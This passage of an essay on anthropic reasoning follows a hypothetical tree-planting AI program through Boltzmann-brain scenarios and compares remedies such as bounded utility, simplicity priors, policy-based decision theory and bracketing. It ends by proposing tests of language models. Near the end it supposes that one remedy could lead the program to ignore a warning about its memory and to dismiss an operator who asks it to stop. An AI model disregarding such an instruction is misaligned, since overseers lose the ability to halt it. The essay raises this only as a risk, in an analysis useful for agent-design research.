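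The rule protects the tree-loving program but not the original one, because raising a reward signal matters to a Boltzmann brain that values it. The author adds that early AIs will probably need much stronger versions of the rule to stay focused on their tasks. A stronger version might also exclude cases in which an act has only a small effect. That would save the original program's project, but it might make the program ignore a real emergency in which it had only a moment left to do some small good.

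Giving a program a goal about trees is also difficult. The program learns about trees through sensors and records, and it may end up valuing a record that reads "healthy" whether or not any tree exists. A Boltzmann brain could contain such a record. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, says it is unclear even what it means to optimise realistic goals in a physical environment. Such an agent has to use a model smaller than its world, and its parts can be modified and may work against each other.

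Some fluctuations do include a real seedling that the program could water. A one-tonne garden has a probability of about e^(−10^72), compared with about e^(−10^69) for a one-kilogram brain. These gardens make up so small a share of the program's possible situations in universe B that a 0.1% credence in universe A easily outweighs them. They would matter only if its credence in universe A were close to e^(−10^72).

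A program with a total-happiness goal is vulnerable in a different way, because Boltzmann brains become overwhelmingly important if it assigns even a tiny probability to universe B.

A simplicity prior doesn't prevent this. *Pascal's Mugging*, named after a wager in which a tiny chance of a vast reward outweighs everything else, explains that the size of a promised reward can grow much faster than the length of its description. Its examples use up-arrow notation, in which 3^^3 means 3^(3^3), or 7,625,597,484,987. Adding one character, another arrow, gives 3^^^3, a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one before. Similarly, "e^(10^122)" is ten characters long, so a theory that predicts this many Boltzmann brains needn't have a long description.

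A common answer to such wagers is a bounded utility function, which never exceeds some maximum. Let H be the total number of units of happiness in the universe, and let the program's utility be

H / (H + 10^15).

Utility is 1/2 when H is 10^15 and approaches 1 as H grows. Universe B contains perhaps e^(10^122) pleasant moments whatever the program does, so utility there is already within about e^(−10^122) of the maximum, and no choice can raise it by more than that. If universe A contains 10^15 units of happiness and the trees would add 100, finishing the project raises utility there by about 2.5 × 10^−14. Even multiplied by the 0.1% credence in universe A, this gain is far larger than any possible gain in universe B, so the program continues the project.

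But the program now acts only because of the 0.1% chance that it lives in a small universe. If it became certain that the universe contained an enormous number of happy beings, it would have almost no reason to help anyone. In an eternally inflating universe with infinite happiness, it would have no reason to help.

A bound also doesn't help the original program, which values its own reward. It may even make the problem worse, since a limit that reduced the value of the finished project from 100 to 50 would cut the project's expected utility from 0.1 to 0.05.

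### Changing how the agent decides

*Anthropic decision theory* (2011), an early account of Armstrong's theory, replaces self-locating credences with facts that all observers can agree on. For the chestnut program, those facts are the probabilities of universes A and B, the number of identical copies in each, and the utility function. The program then picks the policy with the best overall result.

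The result again depends on how it adds up its copies' interests. Suppose each universe contains one ordinary copy.

- If the program maximises the average reward per copy, the project is worth 0.1 and the immediate reward 1, the same as before.
- If it maximises the total reward, the immediate reward wins by a factor of about e^(10^122).
- If it cares only about trees, the project is worth the full 100, because an ordinary copy will finish it in either universe.

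An agent that chooses policies doesn't need a self-locating credence, so it avoids the Dutch book. But it will keep its long-term plans only if its goal gives it reason to. Its designers also have to specify how much each copy of the agent counts, a question they might otherwise overlook.

The last remedy limits how an agent may act on an argument that discredits its own evidence. One commenter on *Forcing Anthropics* thinks a rational agent should never believe it is a Boltzmann brain, even though the hypothesis is reasonable, because it could not then trust its memory or estimate any prior. The commenter concludes that an agent must assume an objective, causal world before it can use decision theory.

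A designer could turn this into a rule for action. Before the program acts on a conclusion, it checks whether the conclusion would make the supporting records unreliable. If so, it keeps acting on its earlier credences. If it had put the chance that it was a Boltzmann brain at one in a million, the project is worth 99.9999 and continues. Unlike Carroll's prior, this rule lets the program keep studying universe B and even believe in it.

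The rule is dangerous because some arguments of this kind are correct. Suppose the program finds a warning in its memory that the memory is faulty. A faulty memory is a poor source of information, so under the rule, the program would ignore the warning. It might also dismiss an operator who says that someone has tampered with its records and asks it to stop, if those records are its only evidence that the message is real.

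Bracketing, Elga's rule for doubtful faculties, handles the warning better. Maggiani explains that ordinary Bayesian updating can't deal with an agent that doubts its own memory. Under bracketing, the evidence is only that the memory *contains* a warning. Suppose the prior probability of a fault is 1 in 1,000, a faulty memory produces this warning one time in 10, and a sound one produces it one time in 100,000. The program should then be about 91% sure that its memory is faulty, even though the fault may have produced the warning.

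Bracketing doesn't guarantee any particular answer in cosmology. With the numbers in Elga's preferred case, the program concludes that the universe is small, and the project is worth almost 100. If the evidence for a large universe were much stronger, the program might assign 99% probability to some other deception, such as a simulation. The project would then be worth little if the deception meant there were no trees.

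### Which goals each remedy protects

The table shows whether the project survives for three versions of the program. The first values its own reward, the second wants to maximize total happiness and also decides for its duplicates, and the third values only trees. The near-zero prior is 10^−30, and the limit on self-discrediting arguments returns the program's credence in universe B to one in a million.

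| Change | Own reward | Total happiness | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ends | Ends | Continues |
| Near-zero prior on universe B | Continues | Ends | Continues |
| No credence in being a Boltzmann brain | Continues | Ends | Continues |
| Simplicity prior that charges for location | Continues | Ends | Continues |
| Bounded utility | Ends | Continues | Continues |
| Choice of policy, all copies equal | Ends | Ends | Continues |
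| Limit on self-discrediting arguments | Continues | Ends | Continues |

Most of the remedies don't work for the total-happiness program because they leave it with some credence in universe B. Even a credence of 10^−30 is far more than enough for Boltzmann brains to determine its choice.

A designer who wasn't sure what a program would end up valuing could combine a bounded utility function with a simplicity prior. The program would then continue the project in all three columns, as long as the bound was high enough to keep the finished project worth more than the immediate reward. It would still give very little weight to what happened in a large universe, and its prior would only be an approximation.

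### Tests on language models

A search in October 2026 found no published tests of language models on Sleeping Beauty or other self-locating problems. The closest papers it found were on more general questions. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) applies Bayesian epistemology to language models, and *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) is about how their beliefs relate to what they do.

A test would need to record both a model's stated beliefs and its choices. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* cites a paper whose title reports that language models' confidences don't align with their actions. A model might therefore say it was probably a Boltzmann brain and continue a long project anyway, or deny it and still take the immediate reward.

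Choices alone wouldn't reveal which belief rule a model was using. *Anthropic decision theory* points out that an agent with SSA and evidential decision theory generally makes the same choices as one with SIA and causal decision theory. For example, both would accept the earlier bet that pays Beauty $2 on tails and costs her $3 on heads. The SIA agent gives tails a credence of 2/3, so she expects to gain about 33 cents each time she accepts. The SSA agent gives tails a credence of 1/2 but reasons that if she accepts once, she accepts at every awakening, so she expects to gain half of $4 minus half of $3, or 50 cents.

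Training data probably also includes many discussions of Sleeping Beauty, so a correct answer might only show that a model has memorized one. A better test would use an unfamiliar story in which the model manages something like the chestnut project. Researchers could vary the number of short-lived duplicates, the reward available to each and the evidence that they exist, then check whether the model gives up the project when its stated credences imply it should.
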